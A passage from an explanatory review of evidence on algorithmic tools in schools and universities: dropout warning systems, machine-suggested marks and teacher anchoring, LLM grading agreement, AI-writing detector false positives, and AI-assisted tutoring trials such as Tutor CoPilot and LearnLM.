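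The finding on race seems to conflict with another result from Perdomo and colleagues. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, white students had scores of about 35 and non-white students about 60. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would therefore reach white students before non-white students at equal risk.

Both findings can be true, because there are two ways to count false alarms. In this example, only the graduation rates are close to Wisconsin's real ones:

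| | White students | Black students |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Graduate on time | 940 | 750 |
| Labelled high risk | 40 | 400 |
| Labelled high risk but graduate on time | 30 | 260 |
| Share of red labels that are false alarms | 75% | 65% |
| Share of graduates who had a red label | 3% | 35% |

A red label is more likely to be a false alarm when the student is white, so white students may get help that others needed more. But among students who go on to graduate, Black students are far more likely than white students to have been labelled red. The first problem matters most if the labels lead to help, and the second matters most if they harm students.

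The state defended DEWS by saying that its predictions "can lead to critical interventions" that stop students dropping out. The evidence on graduation does not rule this out, but it does not prove it either.

### Randomised trials in high schools

Researchers have withheld other warning systems from schools at random, which Wisconsin never did with DEWS. Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017), in *Getting students on track for graduation*, randomly assigned 37 high schools in three Midwestern states to start using EWIMS in 2014–15 and 36 to wait a year. The trial covered 37,671 students in their first or second year of high school.

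| Share of students who | EWIMS schools | Control schools | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed 10% or more of instructional time | 10% | 14% | Yes |
| Failed at least one course | 21% | 26% | Yes |
| Had a GPA of 2.0 or lower | 17% | 19% | No |
| Were suspended at least once | 9% | 9% | No |
| Had too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% | No |

The improvements in absence and course failure are large for one year, but their cause is unclear. Nearly every school implemented little of the seven-step process. EWIMS schools were more likely to have a team responsible for at-risk students, but they did not review data more often than control schools or offer more kinds of help. Some teachers may have passed borderline students once they knew that a failure would get the student discussed at a meeting. That would explain why fewer students failed courses but just as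 many were short of credits, although another possible reason is that a student can fail one course and still stay on track. American Institutes for Research's *New Study Shows Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System Helps Get Students* discloses that the organisation developed EWIMS and ran the laboratory that evaluated it.

The second large trial, reported in *An Efficacy Study of a Ninth-Grade Early Warning Indicator Intervention* (Mac Iver, Stein and colleagues, 2019), covered 41 high schools in Alabama and tested a programme that added staff. In the schools with the programme, a half-time facilitator brought up-to-date records on ninth-graders to a team of teachers, counsellors and support staff. The team met every two weeks to plan help for individual students and check on help already under way, according to the trial's plan, *Getting Students to the Finish Line* (Institute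 of Education Sciences, 2012). The Institute's review of the study puts the programme's cost at about $44,000 per school a year, or about $440 per student with the 100 ninth-graders per school that the plan expected.

The programme had no significant effect on the attendance rate or the share of course credits earned, the two outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance. Course failure did not fall significantly either. Fewer students were chronically absent, but this was a secondary outcome.

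Both trials found less chronic absence, the only result they share. This can happen with almost no change in average attendance, because a student who misses 17 days of a 180-day year instead of 19 is no longer chronically absent. Staff who watch a list of students near the cutoff may be good at moving them just below it. Two more days in school are worth having, but they may do little for the student's chance of graduating, and neither trial's published results include graduation.

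Mac Iver and colleagues think the trial found so little partly because the control schools were doing similar things. Alabama already had a statewide early warning system, and advice on using such systems was widespread. The trial therefore tested an extra team and facilitator more than the flags.

In a later study of one large district by Harvard's Center for Education Policy Research, an early warning system improved attendance, but not among low-income students and not before absence had become chronic (Education Week, 2024). In the centre's *Do Early Warning Systems Work?*, Canbolat, a researcher there, explains that the system didn't help earlier because most tools follow up on absence only after it has happened. *Early Warning for Whom?*, a 2024 policy brief from CEEP, concludes that schools may not be able to reach disadvantaged students through such a system alone. For example, a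 student who misses school because the family has no car still needs a ride after the system alerts staff.

### Whether the help works

If schools lack effective help, a better flag won't raise graduation rates. Dee, Gibbs and colleagues (2026) tested the help separately from the flag in *Unpacking Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in a Large-Scale Dropout-Prevention Experiment*. Two urban districts listed ninth-graders who had at least two of six risk factors, such as poor attendance, low test scores or two failed core courses. The researchers put the 2,528 students in random order, and staff worked down the lists offering places in a programme with a full-time case manager, tutoring, family support and job preparation. Because everyone in the trial had met the criteria, comparing students who were offered a place with those who weren't isolates what the help added.

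The programme had a small and statistically insignificant effect on graduation overall, but the effect differed greatly between two successive cohorts in the same district. Being offered the programme raised graduation in the first cohort, though the evidence for this was weak, and lowered it in the second. Students in the first cohort started the programme as soon as they entered ninth grade and took part in more tutoring. These comparisons suggest that flagging students is more useful when help can begin immediately, but they were exploratory, and the pandemic disrupted the cohorts at different points.

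Other programmes that pair students with adult mentors have also had mixed results. One of them, Check & Connect, reduced dropout in two early trials with 94 and 147 students who had special learning needs. A later trial with 553 ninth-graders found no detectable effect on high school completion, and in another with 9,489 younger students in Chicago, the programme improved attendance only in the middle grades. Education Week (2016) reports that in its first year, Diplomas Now, an intensive programme built around early warning indicators, did not help high school students who were already behind to catch up.

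### What college advisers added

The best evidence on what staff contribute comes from a trial at Georgia State University, studied in *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025). The trial randomly assigned 520 new students to specially trained advisers and 517 to ordinary advising. The trained advisers had software that estimated each student's academic risk. They also reviewed degree plans regularly and held 5,269 meetings, about ten per student. After four years, their students had GPAs 0.16 points higher and six more credits on average. After six years, their graduation rate was 7% higher.

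The trial tested the whole package, so it can't separate the effect of the alerts from that of the advisers. Eleven institutions took part, and Georgia State was the only one with significant positive effects. If the programme had no effect anywhere, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least one site would show a significant improvement on a given outcome.

Schechtman and colleagues asked whether the advisers used private information to choose the right help, not whether they were better than the algorithm at picking students. In one case, a student told an adviser about a medical condition that made long walks difficult, which no academic record would have suggested, and the adviser found a timetable with classrooms close together.

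They call an action "expertly targeted" if it improves the student's result, the adviser chose it because of something the algorithm could not see, and that same information makes the action more helpful. In the notation used earlier for judges, X is the recorded data, U is the private information and Y is the later result. A is the adviser's action, such as recommending a tutor. The test checks whether A and Y are still related among students with the same X. They would not be if advisers acted only on the records and their actions had no effect.

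Five of the 20 kinds of action that advisers logged passed the test, with GPA or staying enrolled as the outcome. Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of the advisers' actions were plausibly expertly targeted. They prove that no analysis of these records alone could establish more than plausibility, because an action can pass the test without expert targeting. Advice that helps everyone equally would pass, and so would useless advice given mainly to students in a family crisis, who then do badly.

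The advisers' written comments often mention money problems, career plans and personal circumstances, which makes the favourable interpretation more credible. But the original risk scores were unavailable, so Schechtman and colleagues used the students' records instead. The study is good evidence that advisers used information the algorithm lacked, but weaker evidence that this is why students did better.

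### Do labels lower expectations?

A warning could harm a student if teachers who see it expect less of the student, call on them less often or suggest easier courses. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that dropout prediction, however accurate, continues a long and racialised history of stigmatising "the dropout". This argument is about what labels mean, and the paper does not measure what teachers do.

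Two students who had founded their school's first Black Student Union after racist incidents wrote in The Markup that the labels "stung". They had learned about DEWS only when a reporter contacted them, so until then it could have affected them only through adults who saw the labels. Their account does not show whether the labels changed how anyone taught them.

Perdomo and colleagues' comparison at the cutoff is the closest available measure of whether red labels harm students. If the labels did serious harm, fewer students just below the line should have graduated than just above it. The confidence interval makes a net loss of more than 2 or 3 percentage points unlikely. But the estimate combines any harm from lower expectations with any benefit from extra help, and the two could cancel out. It also compares red labels with yellow ones, which are themselves warnings. The main users were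 counsellors, who may have passed few of the labels on to classroom teachers.

Researchers could test directly whether a warning changes teachers' judgement by showing them the same essay and school record, with the warning randomly present or absent, and comparing the marks they give and the courses they recommend. To find out whether any difference lasts, a district could give flags to counsellors in every school but to classroom teachers in only half of the schools, chosen at random. Students in both groups of schools would have the same access to help, so a gap in their later marks would show the effect of teachers seeing the flags.

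## Machine-suggested marks and AI-writing detectors

Researchers have run experiments close to the one just described, in which teachers judge identical work shown with different suggested marks or different detector estimates of whether software wrote it. Either can change how a teacher reads the work as well as what she decides.

### How a suggested mark pulls the marker

Suppose a teacher would give an essay 62 out of 100 on her own, and the software suggests 54. If she gives the suggestion a weight of w, her final mark is:

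final mark = own mark + w × (suggested mark − own mark)

If a teacher would give an essay 62 on her own and the machine suggests 54, giving the machine's mark a weight of 0.25 brings hers to 60. Some weight can be sensible, because two imperfect opinions are often better than one. But anchoring may move her mark towards the machine's whether or not the machine's mark deserves any weight. If she sees the 54 before she starts reading, she may never form the view that the essay is worth 62. She may look for weaknesses that would explain a 54 and find some, since nearly every essay has them.

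A clearly wrong suggestion separates anchoring from sensible use, as it does for automation bias. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A list beside it stated which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which deserved 8, and others saw one, which deserved 2. The experiment also randomised whether the 5 appeared to come from a colleague or an algorithm. Teachers then gave their own mark:

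| Suggested mark of 5 | Deserved mark | Teachers' average error, "colleague" | Teachers' average error, "algorithm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

The suggested mark was wrong by three points, and roughly half of that error or more remained after teachers reviewed it, although the list made the right mark easy to work out. When the suggestion was too harsh, the algorithm label increased the remaining error. The paper reports an increase of 22%, or 0.30 points after adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), while the unadjusted averages in the table differ by about 14%. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no clear difference.

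The experiment measures the effect of the label better than the effect of the suggestion, because every teacher saw a suggested grade of 5. Some might have given a generous 4 to a student with one correct answer even without the suggestion. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, a survey experiment described in the AEA RCT Registry, has teachers mark some pieces of work with no suggestion, some with a suggested grade, and some with a suggested grade and a short explanation.

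The effect of the label did not vary significantly with the Greek teachers' years of teaching. It was larger among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but these differences are uncertain.

Goulas and colleagues think teachers did not change the harsh mark mainly because they saw the algorithm as competent. The evidence for this is weak. Teachers rated the algorithm only after they had marked the work, so they may have been justifying their marking. The paper also reports that teachers thought the algorithm was less able than the colleague in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

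### How closely machines agree with human markers

How much weight a teacher should give a suggested mark depends on its accuracy, which researchers usually judge by comparing it with a human mark. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), an AI agent made by Anthropic marked 20 handwritten university exams. Its marks had a correlation of 0.97 with the human marker's, where 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly together, but they were 0.68 marks higher on average. A shift of this kind could turn a fail into a pass, but it doesn't lower the correlation, just as halving every defendant's predicted risk doesn't lower a bail score's AUC.

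Essays are harder to mark consistently. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology assignments that staff at three British universities had already marked. They used a fifth of the assignments to choose prompts and the rest to measure agreement. The table gives the best result that any single model achieved on each measure:

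| University | Rank correlation with human marks | Same degree class as the human mark | Average error (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 0.67 | 62% | 5.0 |
| Nottingham | 0.46 | 57% | 5.1 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 0.43 | 37% | 8.3 |

Older studies of British university marking found correlations between two human markers ranging from 0.47 to 0.93. The best model's correlation with the human marks falls within that range at Cambridge and just below it at the other two universities. But each assignment had only one agreed human mark, so we don't know how closely two people would have agreed on the same work. The Manchester Metropolitan assignments may have been harder for anyone to mark.

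All three models gave marks that were too close to the middle. On average, they marked first-class work (70 and above) about 12 points too low and work below 50 about 12 points too high. Any second marker would do this to some extent, because an assignment with a very high mark is more likely than most to have had a generous first marker. But the models did it more than a human would. If two people's marks have the same spread and a correlation of 0.47, a 10-point gap between two assignments in one person's marks corresponds, on average, to a gap of 4.7 points in the other's. In the models' marks, it corresponded to only 2.5 to 3 points.

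This pattern makes anchoring harmful to the strongest and weakest students. On these figures, a model would typically give about 63 to an assignment that a human marker gave 71. A teacher who moved a quarter of the way towards the model's mark would give it 69, and the student would lose a first.

Corsi and colleagues found that supplying the university's full marking criteria helped none of the models and increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 points. Telling the models not to bunch marks in the middle didn't help either. Combining the models brought no reliable gain over the best single one, because they tended to err in the same direction. All three were above the human mark or all three below it on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were unrelated. Some of these apparent errors may be the human marker's, but similar marks from three chatbots are still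 weaker evidence that the mark is right than a teacher might assume.

The models may also respond more than human markers do to how an essay is written. Their combined mark was related to 20 of the 33 features the researchers measured, such as vocabulary and sentence structure, while human marks were related to five. Averaging three models removes noise and makes such links easier to detect, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. At Nottingham, most of these links were no stronger for machine marks than for human marks.

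Other studies differ on whether machines give higher or lower marks than people. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* reports a study in which two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 bioscience essays and usually gave higher average marks than people did, in one case by 40 marks out of 100. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), machine marks for physics essays averaged 52 and human marks 66. After the researchers gave the software five marked essays as examples, its average rose to 64.

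The apparent large improvement is doubtful because the human markers of the physics essays agreed poorly with one another. A program that gave every essay 66 would match the human average exactly. Software can match both the average and the spread of human marks by learning which marks are common, without learning to tell a good essay from a bad one.

How closely machine grades match human ones seems to depend more on the type of work than on the subject. *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes* reports trials in 2023 and 2024 in which machine and instructor grades for short answers differed very little on average. By contrast, *When LLMs Help* (2026) found substantial disagreement between a language model and teaching assistants over mathematical proofs. Proofs can be hard to grade because an unexpected approach may be correct, and a single error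 can invalidate a proof that looks right.

The political science paper infers large time savings from the similarity of the grades. Instructors would save the most time if they accepted the suggested grades without reading the answers, but then they could not catch the mistakes. If they read every answer to check the suggested grade, they would still do most of the work.

### Suggested comments for teaching assistants

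Machine suggestions may be more useful for feedback than for marks. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, tested this in an introductory economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. For each item in the marking criteria, their software highlighted the relevant sentences in an essay, assessed whether the student had met the requirement and drafted a comment. It left the final comment and score blank for the teaching assistant to fill in.

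The researchers randomly chose half of the students to receive software-assisted feedback on the first of two assignments, and the other half received it on the second. Students who received it wrote revised drafts that were half a standard deviation better, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 70th. But the two groups did equally well on a test after the revision. The comments pointed out which items in the criteria an essay was missing, so students may have learned how to repair that essay without learning more economics.

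According to Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* (2026), the assistants agreed with 88% of the software's judgements about the criteria and corrected the other 12%. As with agreement in bail hearings, these figures don't show how often the software changed an assistant's mind. They also don't show how many of the 88% were wrong. The assistants did tell the researchers that the suggestions helped them find mistakes they had overlooked.

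### The Brazilian school trial

The largest of these trials tested software that gave marks and comments directly to students. Ferman, Lima and Riva, in *Artificial Intelligence, Teacher Tasks and Individualized Pedagogy*, studied about 19,000 students in their last year at 178 state schools in Espírito Santo, Brazil. The students were preparing for the essay in ENEM, the national university entrance exam. All the schools received laptops, and the researchers randomly divided them into three groups:

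| Group | Schools | What students received after each of five practice essays |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | 55 | An immediate predicted mark and standard comments |
| Software and human graders | 55 | Immediate automated feedback, then a mark and comments from a hired grader about three days later |
| Comparison | 68 | No access to the software |

Both versions raised scores on the full essay by about 0.09 standard deviations, according to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Learning in Brazil*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. That would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, and equals about 9% of the gap between state and private schools.

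The human graders added almost nothing to these scores. Scores for proposing a policy, one part of the exam, rose by 0.16 standard deviations with the graders and 0.14 without them. Scores for analysis rose slightly with software alone and did not change with the graders. But the graders did raise the share of students who found the comments "very useful", by 6 percentage points over the comparison group's 44%. Software alone did not change that share.

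The graders also eased the time pressure on teachers. In the comparison group, 23% of teachers felt they had far too little time, compared with 9% in schools with software and graders. In schools with software alone, the share was close to that of the comparison group. Teachers there seem to have done some of the work that the graders did elsewhere, which may explain why the students' scores were so similar. The trial therefore shows that adding paid graders from outside brought little extra when students already had teachers, not that the software could replace human feedback.

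The trial also does not show that the software marked accurately, because more practice and more conversation with teachers could have produced the whole gain. Students with either version wrote about 1.5 more practice essays than the comparison group (around 30% more) and discussed about 35% more essays individually with their teachers. The state later bought the version without graders, which is much cheaper to run. The trial took place in 2019, before teachers had chatbots that could write a detailed comment on an argument.

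### What a detector's flag means

An inaccurate mark on practice work does limited harm, but an AI-writing detector that wrongly flags a student's work can lead to an accusation of cheating. The chance that a flagged student used AI depends on both the detector's accuracy and how common AI use is.

Take an invented detector that catches 80% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. A school runs 1,000 essays through it:

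| | 10% of essays AI-written | 1% of essays AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays | 100 | 10 |
| Correct flags | 80 | 8 |
| Honest essays | 900 | 990 |
| False flags | 18 | about 20 |
| Share of flags that are false | 18% | 71% |

The detector is the same in both columns. When AI use is rare, most of its flags fall on honest students, because there are so many more of them. In general, if p is the share of essays written by AI, s the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of honest essays it flags:

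chance that a flagged essay is AI-written = p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

A flag is more likely to be right when more students cheat, but the number of honest students wrongly flagged hardly changes between the columns. For 99% of flags to be right when 10% of essays are AI-written, the detector could flag only about one in 1,100 honest essays.

The true share of student work that contains AI writing is hard to establish. InDaily's *More than half of university assignments use AI* (2026) reports figures from Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check for plagiarism. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the software detected some AI writing in 53.6% of the Australian university work it checked, and classified 10% of the work as more than 80% AI-written. These figures include the software's mistakes.

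They also cover very different behaviour. In a 2025 British survey cited by Corsi and colleagues, 88% of undergraduates had used AI in preparing assessed work. If a course allows students to ask a chatbot for criticism of a draft, a detector can correctly flag AI use by a student who broke no rule. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) points out that a detector's single score does not distinguish text AI wrote from text it helped to improve.

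Even a small error rate adds up over a degree. If a detector falsely flags each honest essay independently with a 2% chance, a student who submits 20 has a 33% chance of at least one false flag. But the errors probably cluster on students whose style resembles a machine's. Fewer students would then face a false flag, but some would face several and look like repeat offenders.

### How often detectors are wrong

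Researchers can measure how often detectors wrongly flag human writing by testing them on work that students wrote before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on university application essays from that period. Both rarely gave these essays an "AI" label. Pangram made many more mistakes when "mixed" labels, which mean that a person and a machine both contributed, also counted as flags. For GPTZero, counting mixed labels alone made little difference, but accepting less confident results as well raised the false positive rate about tenfold.

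A university that acts only on a detector's most confident results will accuse fewer honest students. But it will also miss more students who mixed AI text with their own. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) says that most detectors struggle with such essays. Students can also buy "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text to evade detection, so those who try hardest to hide their AI use may be the least likely to be flagged.

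The best-known evidence of bias against non-native English speakers comes from Liang and colleagues. As *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts, in 2023 they tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, even though AI had now helped write them.

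A likely reason is that many detectors measure how predictable each word is. Language models tend to produce predictable words, but so do people writing in a second language, who may have a smaller vocabulary.

Later work suggests that the problem depends heavily on the detector. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested several on academic writing by non-native speakers from 2018 to 2022, and their false positive rates ranged from under 1% to nearly 100% on the same texts. Detectors based on the predictability of words did worst, while a more conservative type, which compares likelihoods, produced almost no false positives. Liang's 61.3%, which came from a small set of essays, is therefore a poor estimate for a good current detector. But a school can't assume that its own detector has a low false positive rate.

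Running an essay through a second detector gives less protection than it seems to, because detectors that rely on similar patterns are likely to misclassify the same students' work. In Liang's test, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 of the 91 essays. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the expected number would have been at most three.

Different evidence is more useful. A teacher can ask each flagged student to explain the essay, which tests what the student knows, something the detector doesn't measure. Suppose 60% of flagged students who used AI can't explain their essays, compared with 5% of those who didn't. In the example where 1% of essays are AI-written, about five guilty students and one innocent student would fail both checks, and the share of accusations that are wrong would fall from 71% to 17%. These numbers are also invented, and an anxious student may explain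 honest work badly.

### How a detector report affects the mark

A detector report can lower a student's marks even without an accusation. In an experiment reported in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, teachers marked identical papers with different detector reports attached. They gave lower marks when the report showed a high figure, such as "AI content: 87%", and when it highlighted sentences in red.

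The highlighted sentences were ordinary stock phrases with no obvious errors. The highlighting lowered marks for language even when the report gave a low AI figure. It accounted for about 30% of the variation in language marks left unexplained by other parts of the experiment. The equivalent figures were 12% for originality and 10% for logical structure.

A teacher who believes an AI detector's report might reasonably give less credit for originality. A lower mark for language is harder to justify, because the sentences are the same whoever wrote them. Students might never learn why they lost marks, so they couldn't challenge the reason.

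### Accusations at Australian Catholic University

*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), an investigation for the Australian broadcaster ABC, describes the case of Madeleine, a final-year nursing student at Australian Catholic University (ACU). While she was on a hospital placement, the university accused her of using AI in an assignment and asked her to explain in writing why this might have happened. It took six months to clear her, and her transcript said "results withheld" during the investigation. By then she had missed out on a graduate nursing post, which she blames partly on the incomplete transcript.

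A paramedic student at ACU received a report that marked 84% of his essay as AI-written. When he asked for further evidence, the university sent him the same essay without the highlighting. He supplied dozens of pages to show that he had written it. ABC saw emails in which staff asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice that ACU says it has ended. Students who complained told ABC that the university ignored or dismissed them. It replied to one student that taking ten weeks to issue an allegation was well within the time allowed.

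Turnitin warned that its AI reports should not be the only basis for action against a student. ACU's deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, said the university immediately dismissed any case where the report was the only evidence. But documents obtained by ABC indicate that staff regularly relied on the report alone, and the students interviewed had waited months. ACU stopped using the detector in March 2025, more than a year after it learned of problems with it.

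Nobody outside ACU knows how many students it wrongly accused. Internal documents recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them concerning AI. Broadley called the figures "substantially overstated". She said that ACU dismissed about a quarter of referrals and that about half of confirmed breaches involved AI.

These figures are hard to reconcile. If only 600 referrals concerned something other than AI, they could have produced at most 600 confirmed breaches. AI cases would then account for about another 600 breaches, out of some 5,400 referrals. Only 1,500 referrals were dismissed, so more than half of the total would have ended in neither a dismissal nor a confirmed breach. Either the documents overstated the number of AI cases, as Broadley said, or a great many students faced an allegation that the university never proved. A dismissal doesn't prove that a student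 was innocent, since staff may have lacked evidence.

Staff at the University of Melbourne, like those at ACU, relied on the software. According to Farrago, the university's student magazine, the student union's advocacy service recalls "a lot of panic" after the detector was introduced there in 2023, and says many allegations were based only on its score. The service says that staff training and new rules have improved matters since 2025. The university now requires staff to consider other evidence before they report a student.

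## Suggestions to teachers and tutors during teaching

A teacher who gets a suggested mark for an essay can take time to consider it, but a suggestion during a lesson arrives while a student is waiting for an answer. The main trials of suggestions during teaching involve online tutors who work with one student at a time by text chat, so software can read what both people write. There is less evidence from classrooms, where teachers mostly talk, and to many students at once.

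### How a live suggestion works

Suppose a student adds 1/2 and 1/3 and answers 2/5. An inexperienced tutor might type "Please try again" or give the answer. Tutor CoPilot, a tool from researchers at Stanford University, lets the tutor click a button for suggested replies. The tool replaces names with placeholders and sends GPT-4 the ten most recent chat messages, the lesson topic and a teaching strategy. It then shows the tutor three possible replies based on different strategies. One might ask how many sixths there are in each fraction.

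The tutor can send a suggested reply unchanged, edit it, ask for a new version, choose from seven other strategies or ignore the tool. The student's next message is a first sign of whether the reply helped.

The researchers asked experienced teachers to think aloud about how they would respond to students' mistakes, then designed the tool around their reasoning. The tool has no access to the whiteboard that the tutor and student share. In an early pilot, suggestions took more than 30 seconds to appear, which frustrated the tutors.

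### The Tutor CoPilot trial

Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Tutor CoPilot*, tested the tool with FEV Tutor, which provided online maths tutoring to schools in a southern US district. The students were in grades 3 to 6 and had scored below grade level. They randomly gave the tool to half of 900 tutors, 783 of whom taught 1,013 students in 4,136 sessions between late March and mid-May 2024. The platform matched students with whichever tutor was available, so a student could have a tutor with the tool one day and one without it the next.

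Each session was meant to end with an "exit ticket", a short test that the student takes without the tutor's help and must pass to move on to the next topic. Students passed in 66% of sessions when the tutor had the tool and 62% when the tutor did not, a difference of 4 percentage points (standard error 1.5). The standard error may be too small, because the trial randomised tutors but the main analysis treats one tutor's sessions with different students as independent. Another analysis that allows for differences between tutors gives a difference of 3.7 points, which is still unlikely to be due to chance.

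Tutors used the tool in only 29% of the sessions where they had it. If having it made no difference in the other sessions, its effect when tutors used it would be about 14 points (4 ÷ 0.29). This estimate is probably too high, because tutors with the tool also had extra training, including role-play, and could reuse good questions from earlier suggestions without clicking the button again.

The gains from expert advice looked largest for weaker tutors, which makes sense. Pass rates rose from 56% to 65% among students of the lowest-rated third of tutors, and from 61% to 68% among students of the least experienced third. This finding is less certain than the overall effect. In the researchers' model, the gain was about 6 points larger for the lowest-rated third than for the highest-rated third, with a standard error of 3.6, so the difference could be due to chance.

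The tool also changed what tutors wrote. Tutors with it were about 10% more likely to ask students to explain their thinking and about 10% less likely to offer generic praise such as "That's a good try!" The lowest-rated tutors asked for more explanations, and the highest-rated tutors gave away fewer answers. These changes were small in absolute terms. Requests for explanations made up about 3% of messages, so a 10% increase means roughly one more request every six sessions. That increase alone seems unlikely to explain the higher pass rate. Hints and explanations of concepts may have mattered more, but the researchers left them out of this analysis because their software couldn't identify them reliably.

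Wang and colleagues found no effect on maths tests at the end of the year. But this is weak evidence about whether the tool affects test scores, because the average student had only about four sessions during the trial, and only some of those were with a tutor who had the tool. The researchers estimate that a full year with the tool would raise test scores by 0.024 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 51st. Even that estimate assumes that passing more exit tickets causes higher test scores, when students who pass more of them may do better in tests anyway. The tool is cheap, though, with language model fees of about $20 per tutor per year.

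### Drafts that a tutor must approve

Tutor CoPilot makes suggestions only when the tutor asks for them. In a 2025 trial in five UK secondary schools, LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, instead drafted every message, and a tutor decided whether to send it. Google and Eedi, a maths platform, report the results in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025).

The trial covered 165 students aged 13 to 15. When students got a question wrong, 91 received a pre-written hint, and the other 74 were offered a chat with one of 17 remote tutors, all qualified teachers. For each chat, the platform randomly chose whether the tutor wrote the messages or checked LearnLM's drafts. The student's screen looked the same either way. LearnLM received the question, the student's wrong answer and a description of the misunderstanding behind it, which is far more information than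 software would have in most lessons.

| Share of students who | Written hint | Tutor alone | Tutor checking LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got at least one further attempt on the topic right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Students did about equally well on the original topic after either kind of chat. On the next topic, they did 5.5 percentage points better after a chat with LearnLM's drafts, but the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points, so the drafts may have made no difference. The trial could also have understated the drafts' benefit, because the same tutors ran both kinds of chat and may have used what they learned from the drafts when writing their own messages. Three of the five tutors interviewed said they had picked up new ways of teaching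 from the drafts. A tutor took part in every chat, so the trial doesn't show how well LearnLM would have taught alone.

### Good drafts or light checking?

Tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4% counting those in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. Pacing was the most common reason for an edit, at 44%. The drafts tended to include more questions about why an answer was right after the student had understood and wanted to move on. Another 34% of edits made a message clearer or more accurate, and 20% changed its tone.

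The paper reports only five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. In one, LearnLM told a student that they had answered "Certain" when they had answered "Impossible". But the review that found these errors covered only the 926 drafts that tutors had changed. Any mistake in a draft that a tutor sent unchanged would be among the other 2,691 and missing from the count. Tutors caught some mistakes, but we can't work out what share from this count.

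A high approval rate can't settle this either. Suppose LearnLM writes 1,000 drafts, of which 50 contain a serious mistake, and that two invented tutors each change 200 of the sound drafts for reasons of style:

| | Careful tutor | Hasty tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Sound drafts sent unchanged (out of 950) | 750 | 750 |
| Mistaken drafts sent unchanged (out of 50) | 5 | 40 |
| Overall approval rate | 75.5% | 79% |

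The hasty tutor lets through eight times as many mistakes, but the approval rates are almost the same.

Some evidence suggests that the real tutors read the drafts, since they rewrote many of them and even deleting an emoji requires looking at the message. But it doesn't require checking the maths, and the tutors may not have had long to do so. In a small simulation after the trial, with other tutors playing the students, tutors who checked drafts could handle about 41 chats an hour, compared with 35 when they wrote everything themselves. At 41 chats an hour, a tutor has about 87 seconds per chat. A typical chat has about eight drafts, which leaves 11 seconds to read each student message, check the draft and make any changes. This may be enough for a line of school arithmetic, but it leaves little time to consider whether a different question would be better. The simulation pushed tutors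 to their limit, so they may have had longer in the trial itself.

Researchers could get a clearer answer by putting known mistakes into a random share of drafts and counting how many the tutors catch, using role-play so that no real student receives one. They could also record how long each draft stays on the screen, since a tutor who approves long drafts as quickly as short ones probably isn't reading them closely. Teachers who took no part in the chats could check a random sample of the approved drafts to estimate how many mistakes reached students, whoever was at fault.

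### Glasses that show who needs help

Teachers also have to choose which students to help during a lesson. *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education* (Holstein and Aleven, 2021) describes Lumilo, a pair of glasses that a teacher wears while each student works with maths software on a computer. The software tracks every step and mistake. When the teacher looks around the room, the glasses display a symbol above each student's head, such as a red question mark for a student unlikely to master a skill without help. The teacher can then call up examples of a student's recent errors.

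Teachers used these examples and what they knew about their students to second-guess the software. In one pilot lesson, the glasses indicated that a seventh-grader might be off task. The teacher thought this was out of character, asked how the student was feeling and learned that the student had just been through a break-up.

Holstein, Aleven and their colleague Bruce McLaren tested the glasses in 18 classes taught by eight teachers. They randomly assigned each class to have its teacher wear the full version, a basic version that could show a student's screen but gave no alerts, or no glasses. Students took tests on solving equations before and after working with the software for two lessons. Those whose teachers wore the full version learned more than students in either of the other two groups.

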